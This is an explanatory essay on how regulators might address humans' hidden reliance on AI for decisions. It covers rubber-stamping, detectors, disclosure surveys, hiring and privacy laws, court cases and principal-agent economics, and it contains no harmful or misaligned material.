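# Regulating hidden AI delegation through liability, sign-off, procurement records and compute use

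## What AI delegation is and why outsiders cannot see it

AI delegation means letting an AI system settle a judgement that a human is supposed to make, whether or not a human formally approves the result. Law, contract or professional custom assigns some decisions to a particular person. For example, a judge sets the sentence, and an insurance programme may require a licensed reviewer to decide each claim. AI systems can now do much of the reasoning behind such decisions, and the person in charge can let the system's answer stand.

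AI delegation is hard to regulate mainly because outsiders cannot see it. A reviewer who approves four hundred AI recommendations in a morning has delegated four hundred judgements, yet each decision goes out under a human name and looks exactly like one that somebody thought about. A law against delegation would forbid something that inspectors cannot see. Regulators could instead target things that inspectors can see, such as harmful outcomes, signatures, purchasing records and the use of computing power, but this works only if these track the hidden conduct closely enough. How closely they do depends on what exactly is hidden.

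### From drafting to deciding

AI's role in a decision can range from drafting to advising to deciding. When a human has already settled the matter and the AI only drafts the letter, the AI is a tool, and using it is not delegation. When the AI advises, it recommends an outcome, and the human weighs that recommendation against everything else in the case. The AI decides when its output takes effect on its own or when a human approves it without looking.

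This scale has many intermediate points, and people can move along it without ever choosing to hand anything over. An AI that summarises a case file is nominally drafting, but it also selects which facts the human will see. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that whoever controls the evidence and the alternatives can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. Rules that forbid AI only at the last step don't cover this influence. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected the AI policies that clients write for freelancers. Several barred AI from "making final decisions" without defining which decisions counted.

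People can delegate a decision to an AI system whether or not the system can take actions itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes "copilots", which produce content on request, from "autopilots", which take actions towards a goal on a user's behalf. An autopilot makes delegation easier, but a reader who never disagrees with a chatbot has also delegated the decision to it, even if the chatbot only writes text.

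The amount of work an AI does is an equally poor guide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between handing over work, review and decisions inside the companies that build the most advanced AI. On a six-level scale of automation, Anthropic puts more than 90% of its research and development work at or above the level where AI does large chunks under close human direction. It says its model Claude leads 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Senior staff still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. A company can thus automate most of its work while its staff keep making the main decisions, and a small office with one chatbot subscription could hand over its main decisions while its staff still do most of the work.

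A formal approval step doesn't determine how much is delegated either. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. In one, the computer acts only if a human approves; in the next, it acts unless a human vetoes in time. They argue that the human's causal role differs in kind between the two. Mandatory sign-off, a named human's formal approval, gives the human the first role. But Baum and Laux state explicitly that a person who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement provides no oversight. Approving an AI output without examining the case is rubber-stamping, and it is delegation in the full sense.

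Delegation can also be open. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats it as an arrangement in which authority, responsibility and accountability pass together to whoever takes on the task. In hidden delegation, control over the outcome passes to the machine while the person who signed remains responsible.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) named this split in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. A boss who knows little about a proposal can always overrule it, but she risks choosing something worse, so she approves it. Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model of this is mostly relevant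 to licensed sign-off.

Two points in their account apply directly to AI delegation. Rubber-stamping can be a badly informed superior's best available choice rather than a sign of laziness. Overload also leads to rubber-stamping, because a superior with too many decisions has no time to learn about any of them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as potentially harmful, and staff read about 50. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction to firms that use AI and examines whether the system's output goes to the worker who does the task or to a supervisor who holds the formal right to decide.

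A human has real authority over a decision that involves AI if she understands the case, can reject the AI's answer without penalty, and would change the outcome by disagreeing.

Understanding takes more than a summary and a confidence score. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* counts approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections and ask for further checks. It notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint human-AI performance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that the person needs competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, as well as information. The ability to refuse can disappear unnoticed. If a manager asks for a written justification of every override but never of an approval, the reviewer soon learns that approving is less work. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) illustrates effect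 on the outcome with a physician who disputes an AI diagnosis. The tool must let her revise the result, and her revision must be the one that takes effect.

This last condition concerns what *would* happen if the human disagreed. If a reviewer agrees with the AI in every case this month, her record is the same whether she has full real authority or none.

### The claims contractor

In an invented example, a contractor handles 1,000 claims a day for a public insurance programme that requires a licensed reviewer to decide each one. A reviewer who does the job properly spends 15 minutes on each claim, at a cost of $20, and gets 5% of claims wrong. An AI system costs $0.50 per claim and gets 3% wrong. Each wrong decision costs the claimant $400.

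| One day, 1,000 claims | Reviewer decides | Reviewer rubber-stamps the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent examining claims | 250 hours | almost none |
| Cost of deciding | $20,000 | $500 |
| Expected wrong decisions | 50 | 30 |
| Expected loss to claimants | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Contents of each file | claim documents, outcome, letter of reasons, reviewer's name and licence number, date | the same |

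The contractor saves $19,500 a day by rubber-stamping, minus a few seconds' pay for each click, and nothing in the files shows this. A wrong decision looks the same as a right one until somebody works through the claim again. An auditor who did that for a whole day's claims would expect to find 50 errors in the honest contractor's files and 30 in the rubber-stamping contractor's, and might well mistake one contractor for the other.

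The example assumes that the AI decides more accurately than the human, to separate the question of accuracy from the question of who has authority. Perhaps the programme should let the AI decide, but it should make that choice openly, and it has promised claimants that a licensed human will decide.

### Text, logs and the reviewer's head

An inspector who suspects the contractor would naturally start with the letters of reasons, because software can estimate whether a machine wrote them.

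The best of these detectors work well on unedited AI prose. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, describes Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas's audit of detectors on 1,992 passages, from news articles to résumés. On medium and long passages, the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, while an open-source baseline flagged between 30% and 78% of human writing as AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Two of them flagged none of 495 human passages, and all three caught nearly all the passages AI wrote from a plain prompt. When the AI was given samples of a particular author's writing to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its passages, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

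Editing makes detection even less reliable. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model polish the wording of 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract. They flagged fewer than 4% of the AI versions after these had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewords text to get it past detectors. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different humanizer, so such results date quickly and depend on the tool. In *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), only one of five detectors separated human originals well from AI rewrites of the same content, and at an even cut-off it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

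Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not help the inspector much. Suppose a reviewer studies a claim for 15 minutes, decides to refuse it and asks an AI to write the letter. The detector correctly flags the letter, even though she made the decision herself. A colleague who adopts an AI's refusal without reading it and types her own two-sentence letter has delegated the decision, but the detector correctly finds no AI text. Karr and colleagues similarly argue that, in scholarship, detector scores pick up traces of a model in the wording but cannot establish whose ideas or analysis a text contains. Many official decisions also consist only of a code in a database field, which leaves no prose to test.

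Usage logs can show an inspector that the reviewer opened the AI's recommendation at 10:42 and approved the claim at 10:57. They can't show how much the recommendation influenced her decision, or whether she spent those 15 minutes on the claim or on her email. Her agreement with the AI means little in any single case, because two competent decision-makers will usually agree. If the claims are yes-or-no questions and the errors are independent, an honest reviewer and the AI in the example reach the same answer in about 92% of claims (0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.923). Logs also cover only the systems that somebody thought to log. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, from a multi-country survey, 70% used free public AI tools at work and 42% used tools from their employer.

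The reliance itself happens in the reviewer's head, and she may not see it clearly either. People with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over their own judgement or contrary evidence, don't feel that they are deferring. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could in principle have reached the same judgement independently from one whose judgement could not have the same content without the system. Their example of the second is a clinician who has worked for a long time with an AI early-warning system in intensive care. Even when she overrides the system, she draws on a sense of danger that it helped to form. Whether she "really decided" is then a matter of degree, and her honest testimony would not settle it. A single file can't narrow that uncertainty, but tests across many cases can, as later sections discuss.

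### What people admit

Workers are often not fully honest about their AI use. Over half of the employees in the Melbourne Business School survey said they had avoided revealing their use of AI and had presented AI content as their own. Among 2,037 working US adults, the share who admitted presenting AI content as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, according to a survey by WalkMe, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*. Atlassian, another software company, surveyed about 1,000 US knowledge workers in spring 2026, and nearly 80% said they were open about AI with managers and peers. These results can all be true, since the surveys covered different populations and a person who is usually open may still have hidden something once.

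All of them rely on self-report, which is unreliable here. The University of Chicago describes a study in which Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Both figures estimate the share of students who use AI, so the gap suggests that people understate their own use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of office workers, cites a similar shortfall of up to 40%. In *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, a Chicago Booth Review interview, the host suggested that workers might instead over-report where employers want to see AI in use, and Imas agreed that context matters.

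Workers may conceal AI use out of habit as well as by design. Of the 41 freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, the largest group, 16, disclosed AI use only if a client asked. In the follow-up surveys, 8.6% of workers said they would volunteer that they had used AI, while 25.9% of clients expected them to. Most workers assumed that clients could tell anyway, but clients were much less sure. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in research, often described disclosure as an honour system because nobody verifies it.

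People who disclose AI use also risk losing trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Assuring people that a human had reviewed the output did not remove the penalty. According to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, the penalty appears whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, though exposure by a third party reduces trust even more. In an Atlassian experiment, 961 workers judged an identical email, and those who read that AI had helped with it were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend its writer for a prominent project. In workplaces that celebrate AI, the stigma of laziness nearly vanished,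 so the penalty depends on local norms and may fade.

People who delegate work to AI currently have an incentive to hide it. They are certain to face a penalty if they disclose it, but otherwise face one only if someone finds out, which is unlikely with current detection methods.

Nearly all these figures measure the use of AI, which is often harmless, rather than delegation. The closest measure of delegation is probably in the Melbourne survey, where 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it. That figure still includes trivial tasks as well as serious ones.

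### Four things a regulator can see

If neither inspection nor questioning reveals who decided, regulators can target a proxy, which is something they can observe in place of the conduct they want to regulate. There are four main candidates.

- **Harmful outcomes.** Liability rules make the contractor pay when a wrong decision hurts a claimant, whoever or whatever made it.
- **A licensed person's signature.** Sign-off rules require a named human with a licence to lose to approve each decision.
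- **Purchasing records.** Procurement rules look at which AI systems an organisation bought, for what purpose and on what terms.
- **Computing use.** Compute rules meter the work that goes into training or running AI systems, in operations, chip-hours or tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

Using any of these proxies encourages gaming, which means satisfying the proxy without the conduct it should indicate. The claims contractor already does this with signatures. It adds 1,000 valid signatures to its files each day, though hardly anyone has read a claim.

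## Laws that regulate delegation directly

Some laws attach duties directly to reliance on AI instead of using a proxy. In New York City and California, whether the rules cover a piece of software depends on how much people rely on its output. European data protection law gives individuals rights against decisions in which no human took part. Texas and Illinois reserve certain tasks for humans. Under all of these laws, an organisation's duties depend on how much it relies on AI, which it knows better than anyone else and often gains by understating.

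### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in outcome by sex and race, post a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties apply only if the tool's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's implementing rule defines this as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

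Two employers can therefore run the same software on the same applicants, and only one of them may need an audit. The employer knows which weights it uses, but the software vendor may not know, and the applicant almost never does.

Even an employer that reports its weights honestly can misjudge how much it relies on a tool. Suppose an employer ranks candidates by a weighted total of 30% for an AI score, 35% for an interview and 35% for references. The AI score has the smallest weight, so on a plain reading the law does not apply. But interviewers and referees tend to give everyone similar marks. If their marks each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the AI scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the three are independent, then the AI score contributes (0.30 × 20)² = 36 to the variance of the totals, and the other two contribute (0.35 × 4)² = 1.96 each. The AI score therefore accounts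 for about 90% of the variation in candidates' totals.

Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study by Wright and colleagues, reports that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audits and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices. The investigators could not calculate a violation rate, because an employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it preferred not to publish. Other employers might have notified candidates by email or posted the documents on a page that was hard to find.

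Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Some of the missing audits may even be a good sign, since Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers had stopped using the tools without any enforcement.

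Employers have good financial reasons to stay silent. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each day of use. The law also treats failures to notify candidates as separate violations, so the maximum could be higher. An employer that sees a 1% chance of paying $547,500 faces an expected cost of $5,475 a year. But publishing an unfavourable audit could help somebody bring a much larger discrimination case, so an employer may be better off never finding out how its tool treats different groups.

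The audits that employers did publish are consistent with this. They report "impact ratios", each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, and US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 ratios in the audits from the field study were above 0.8. The published audits can't show whether employers with bad results withheld them or the tools were really that even-handed.

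Gerchick and colleagues also spent hundreds of hours on a longer search of their own. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software. The gap suggests that many employers had to consider whether the law applied to them, and that few publicly concluded that it did. It doesn't show how many broke the law, because some of this software doesn't score or rank people, and some of these companies may not use it on New York applicants.

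### The Comptroller's audit and its aftermath

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department received only two complaints about such tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

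The 17 potential violations involved companies that had already published bias audits, so they are not evidence that employers were dodging the law's scope. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers had identified all 32 companies from those audits. The potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where the results appeared. The city's failure to catch them shows weak enforcement even where the evidence was on a public website, but the comparison leaves out employers that had posted nothing.

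The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations that didn't rely on complaints. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because widespread non-compliance would produce very little evidence under this law. A few months earlier, its then commissioner had told the City Council, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise.

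Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In May 2026 a council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department, with a complaints portal. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, and it uses the 2021 definition unchanged.

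The department has also promised to use more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It could use these to test an employer's claim that the law does not apply to it, for example by asking a recruiter what she does with a low score. But the department must first choose an employer to question, and it has few leads on those that disclose nothing.

### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025 (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). They take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business covered by the state's privacy law uses a system's output to make a significant decision "without human involvement" in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare.

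*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This nearly defines real authority, though it does not explicitly require that the reviewer be able to refuse the AI's answer without penalty. A business can document the first condition with training records and the third with a job description. The second condition separates a decision from a rubber stamp, but it leaves the least trace in files and logs.

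A business that meets the test avoids several duties. It would otherwise have to notify people before using the system, explain the output on request and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, points out that sufficient human involvement lets an organisation avoid "burdensome compliance activities". The exemption gives businesses a reason to train their reviewers and let them disagree with the system, which is presumably what the regulator wants. But a business whose reviewers only click "approve" can claim the same exemption until somebody challenges it. In the meantime, it does not have to send the notice, which would have had to describe the human's role in the decision.

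An earlier draft also covered systems whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision, a scope that Debevoise's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025) described as broader than most existing regulation. CPPA narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). One commenter asked how the agency would evaluate human involvement in practice, especially at businesses with few staff. In response, CPPA defended the definition as targeting use of the technology without human involvement, which it considered higher-risk.

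Other states have kept a lower threshold. Colorado's new law, which takes effect on the same day as California's rules, covers output that is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Connecticut will require disclosure from October 2027 when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). A low threshold makes it harder for employers to deny that the law applies to them. An employer can plausibly say that a score was not its most important criterion, but less plausibly that its recruiters ignored a score the company pays for. However, such a law also covers careful reviewers who weigh the AI's advice and decide for themselves, so it regulates AI advice in general and not only delegation.

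Illinois goes further and requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for specified employment purposes, whether or not they rely on it. A software invoice could prove such use. But the state has postponed the detailed rules on when and how to give this notice, so it is too early to say whether employers disclose more readily when the duty depends on use rather than reliance.

### Rights against solely automated decisions

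Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

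Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by putting a human at the end of the process. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The company knows whether its reviewer meets that standard and benefits if others believe she does. The person affected has a strong reason to challenge that claim but usually sees only the result.

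Responsibility is harder to assign when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and other businesses. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weightings as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that people could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank would be unable to explain the score and the bureau would have no duty to do so.

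The ruling closed that gap, but SCHUFA's duties now depend on how much its customers rely on the score, which the customers know better than SCHUFA does. Both SCHUFA and its customers have an interest in playing down that reliance. In response to the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola challenged the companies' use of automated systems in the Dutch courts. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and it said that specialist staff had investigated the software's warnings before anyone lost an account. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the staff's role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not made clear what qualifications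 and knowledge the staff had. In the companion case, the court ordered Ola to disclose how it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles.

The two Dutch courts reached different conclusions from much the same account of Uber's procedures. The appeal court required Uber to prove meaningful human involvement and found its proof inadequate, so it did not need to establish what any employee had thought. Uncertainty counted against Uber, which held the evidence and so was best placed to resolve it.

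Recent reforms mostly change the legal consequences of automating a decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and it allows most such decisions provided that people can get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that companies can use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Both changes make openly automated decisions easier to justify, so companies gain less by pretending that a human decided. They also weaken the original right, so companies may automate more decisions as they become more open about doing so.

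### Tasks reserved to humans

A legislature can also prohibit delegating a task to a machine. As early as 1978, France's data protection law barred judges from using an automated profile of a person as the basis for a ruling that assessed that person's behaviour.

Texas strictly limits delegation in health insurance. Under SB 815, in force since September 2025, a utilisation review agent (a company that judges whether treatment is medically necessary) may not use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Such systems include software that only suggests or recommends a decision. Because of the word "partly", an agent cannot defend itself by arguing that a human had the larger role, though it can still deny that software contributed to the decision at all. Other states' laws instead require a physician to review denials, which raises the separate problem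 of sign-off.

The Texas law also restricts automated refusals but not automated approvals, and it permits AI for administrative support and fraud detection. Suppose an insurer's software approves 920 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 80 to a doctor without any recommendation. The doctor knows that the software has already approved the easy cases. If she refuses most of the 80, she may have judged each case on its merits, or she may have taken the lack of an automatic approval as a hint to refuse. Either way, the insurer can describe the software as a sorting tool, and the refusals carry the doctor's name.

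The Texas insurance commissioner may inspect an agent's use of automated systems at any time. This has an advantage over waiting for complaints because an inspector can see whether the software shows reviewers a recommended refusal, and its design may settle the matter. If the software produces only a summary, the inspector must still determine how much the summary influenced the doctor.

In August 2025, Illinois passed a law on psychotherapy that restricts AI use according to the task. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or generate treatment plans without their review and approval. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

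The ban on therapeutic communication is by far the easiest of these to enforce. A client who talks to a chatbot has a transcript and can complain, and an investigator can test the same service. But nobody outside the consulting room sees whether a therapist changed a treatment plan because she agreed with the AI or because she was tired. The therapist knows, at least roughly, but admitting it could put her licence at risk or lead to a fine. Reserving a task for humans works best when a machine would have to do something visible to perform it.

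### Reconstructing reliance in court

Defenders of these laws can reply that reliance on a machine is no more private than a motive, and courts establish motives all the time. They decide whether a defendant intended to deceive and whether an employer's stated reason for a dismissal was the real one. They can compel documents, question witnesses and draw conclusions from gaps in the evidence.

Courts have used the burden of proof and indirect evidence to assess whether decisions were automated. The Amsterdam appeal succeeded because the court required Uber to prove its account. In the SCHUFA case, the German court that referred the dispute had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was inadequate. That pattern does not show what any one loan officer was thinking, since the score and the officer's decision might both reflect the same bad credit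 history, but it makes it hard to treat the score as a minor input. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against the hiring-software company Workday to proceed. The applicant, Derek Mobley, said he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. The judge accepted that such timing made automation more plausible but did not find that software had rejected him.

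An organisation could undermine the timing evidence by holding its rejections until office hours, but other evidence is harder to fake afterwards. A court can compare the AI's recommendations with the final decisions over several years, or ask a reviewer to explain a case she was meant to have studied. These inquiries are possible only if the records have been kept and someone has a reason to pursue them.

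The drivers were unusually well placed to bring a challenge. They knew they had lost their accounts, had a legal right to request their data, and had a union's support. They still waited from 2020 until 2023 for the appeal ruling, and a further Dutch ruling that year held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties because it had not fully complied with the disclosure order. A rejected job applicant in New York may not know that software scored her, and so has no particular reason to sue or call 311.

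A court may also act too late to give people the notice they needed. If it finds after three years that a company relied on a machine, it can order disclosure or compensation. Local Law 144 requires employers to notify candidates ten business days before using the tool, when candidates can still ask for an alternative process or apply elsewhere. An employer will give that notice on time only if it admits, before anyone has questioned it, that the software will carry enough weight for the law to apply.

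## What makes an observable signal a good target for regulation

A regulator who cannot see how much a company relies on AI faces much the same problem as an insurer who cannot see whether a customer locks her doors. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. One party acts, and another bears some of the consequences without being able to see what the first did. Since the 1970s, they have worked out when a visible signal can stand in for the hidden action and when relying on one does more harm than good. Most of their models concern pay, but a fine for a bad signal creates much the same incentives as a bonus for a good one.

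### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled a principal, who wants something done, and an agent (here a person or firm, not an AI system), who does it. The agent privately chooses how much effort to make, and effort and luck produce a result that both parties can see. If the agent's pay does not depend on the result, she has no financial reason to try, but if it depends heavily on the result, she is penalised for bad luck as well as low effort. Holmström asked when a second signal would help the principal write a better contract.

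His answer is now called the informativeness principle: an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the hidden act beyond what the result already carries. Let *e* be the act, *x* the result and *y* the additional signal. The signal is worthless when

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x).

The left side is the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together when the agent chooses *e*. On the right side, *e* appears only in the first factor, so once the principal knows the result *x*, the probability of seeing any particular *y* is the same whatever the agent did.

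In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) illustrates this with burglary insurance. Suppose a customer's precautions affect whether burglars get in but not how much they take. The insurer should then charge her a fixed deductible for any break-in, because the break-in is evidence about her precautions. The deductible should not rise with the size of the loss, which adds no further evidence.

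How strongly a contract should respond to a signal depends on the signal's likelihood ratio. In the version of the model with two levels of effort, this is the probability of the signal under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. The best contract raises the agent's pay when the ratio is above 1 and lowers it when the ratio is below 1, and the adjustment grows as the ratio moves further from 1.

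Under the informativeness principle, even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free to collect and use. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result in the field, and it has influenced work on regulation as well as pay. Holmström noted in 1979 that it doesn't show how valuable a signal is, which matters when collecting the signal costs money. He suggested collecting expensive signals only after bad results or for a random sample of cases.

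Dye and Sridharan (2005), in *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, found a further limit that applies when the agent also supplies the information. If the agent must be motivated both to work and to report honestly afterward, informativeness alone no longer determines whether a variable belongs in the contract. Regulators of AI delegation will often face this situation, because the company under suspicion usually keeps the logs.

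### The five-minute review

Suppose the public insurance programme from the earlier example starts recording how long each claim file stays open. At first, the record has no consequences. The file stays open for more than five minutes in 95% of real reviews. It also does in 10% of rubber-stamped ones, perhaps because the reviewer stepped away from the desk. A file open for more than five minutes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/10 = 9.5 in favour of a real review.

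An auditor can multiply this ratio by her starting odds that a review is real to get her updated odds. If she first thought a review was as likely to be real as not, the odds after seeing that it is long are 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

The programme then announces that it will investigate short reviews. Reviewers who rubber-stamp claims start leaving the file open longer, and 80% of rubber-stamp reviews now last more than five minutes. The ratio falls to 95/80, or about 1.19, so there is only a 54% chance that someone really examined the claim in a long review.

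| What the auditor sees | Share of real reviews | Share of rubber stamps | Likelihood ratio | Chance the review was real, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over five minutes, before the rule | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Over five minutes, after the rule | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Five minutes or less, before the rule | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 5% |
| Five minutes or less, after the rule | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
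| Valid signature | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The signature appears in every file whether or not anyone read the claim, so an auditor can't use it as evidence that the signer made the decision. Signatures are still useful because they identify a person to hold responsible.

The auditor's conclusion also depends on her initial belief. If she thinks only one review in five is real, seeing a long review raises her estimate of the probability that it is real to 70% before the announcement, but only to 23% after it.

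A short review remains fairly strong evidence of rubber-stamping even after the announcement, so the rule still catches contractors who don't bother to fake long ones. A long review, however, no longer clears anyone. Counting long reviews across many files also helps, but only while the fakers are careless. Among 1,000 claims, an honest contractor would have about 950 long reviews and a rubber-stamping one about 800, and chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. A more careful contractor could write a script that holds 95% of its files open for a plausible time, and its total would then match the honest contractor's.

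Economists often call this pattern Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the example, it breaks down because rubber-stampers change their behaviour, and how far it does so depends on what faking costs them. Rubber-stamping saves the contractor $19.50 per claim. If a reviewer had to watch the file for five minutes, faking would cost about $6.67 in wages, and the contractor would still save $12.83. If she can open 30 files at once in separate browser tabs, the cost falls to about 22 cents per claim.

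A better signal would be easy to produce for a reviewer who did the work and hard for one who didn't. For example, someone who has studied a claim can answer a question about it in seconds, while someone who hasn't must first study it or ask the AI.

### Tasks that are measured unequally well

A worker who doesn't fake a signal may still neglect whatever it doesn't capture. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills tested.

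In their model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure at all. She does some of both without any bonus. The best bonus rate for test scores is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on teaching basic skills and higher-order thinking, respectively. The C terms describe how the cost of effort on each task changes as the teacher does more of either, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the rate at which extra effort on basic skills displaces effort on higher-order thinking. The numerator is the value of more effort on basic skills minus the value of the effort it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the test is noisy (σ₁²) and the teacher dislikes risk (*r*).

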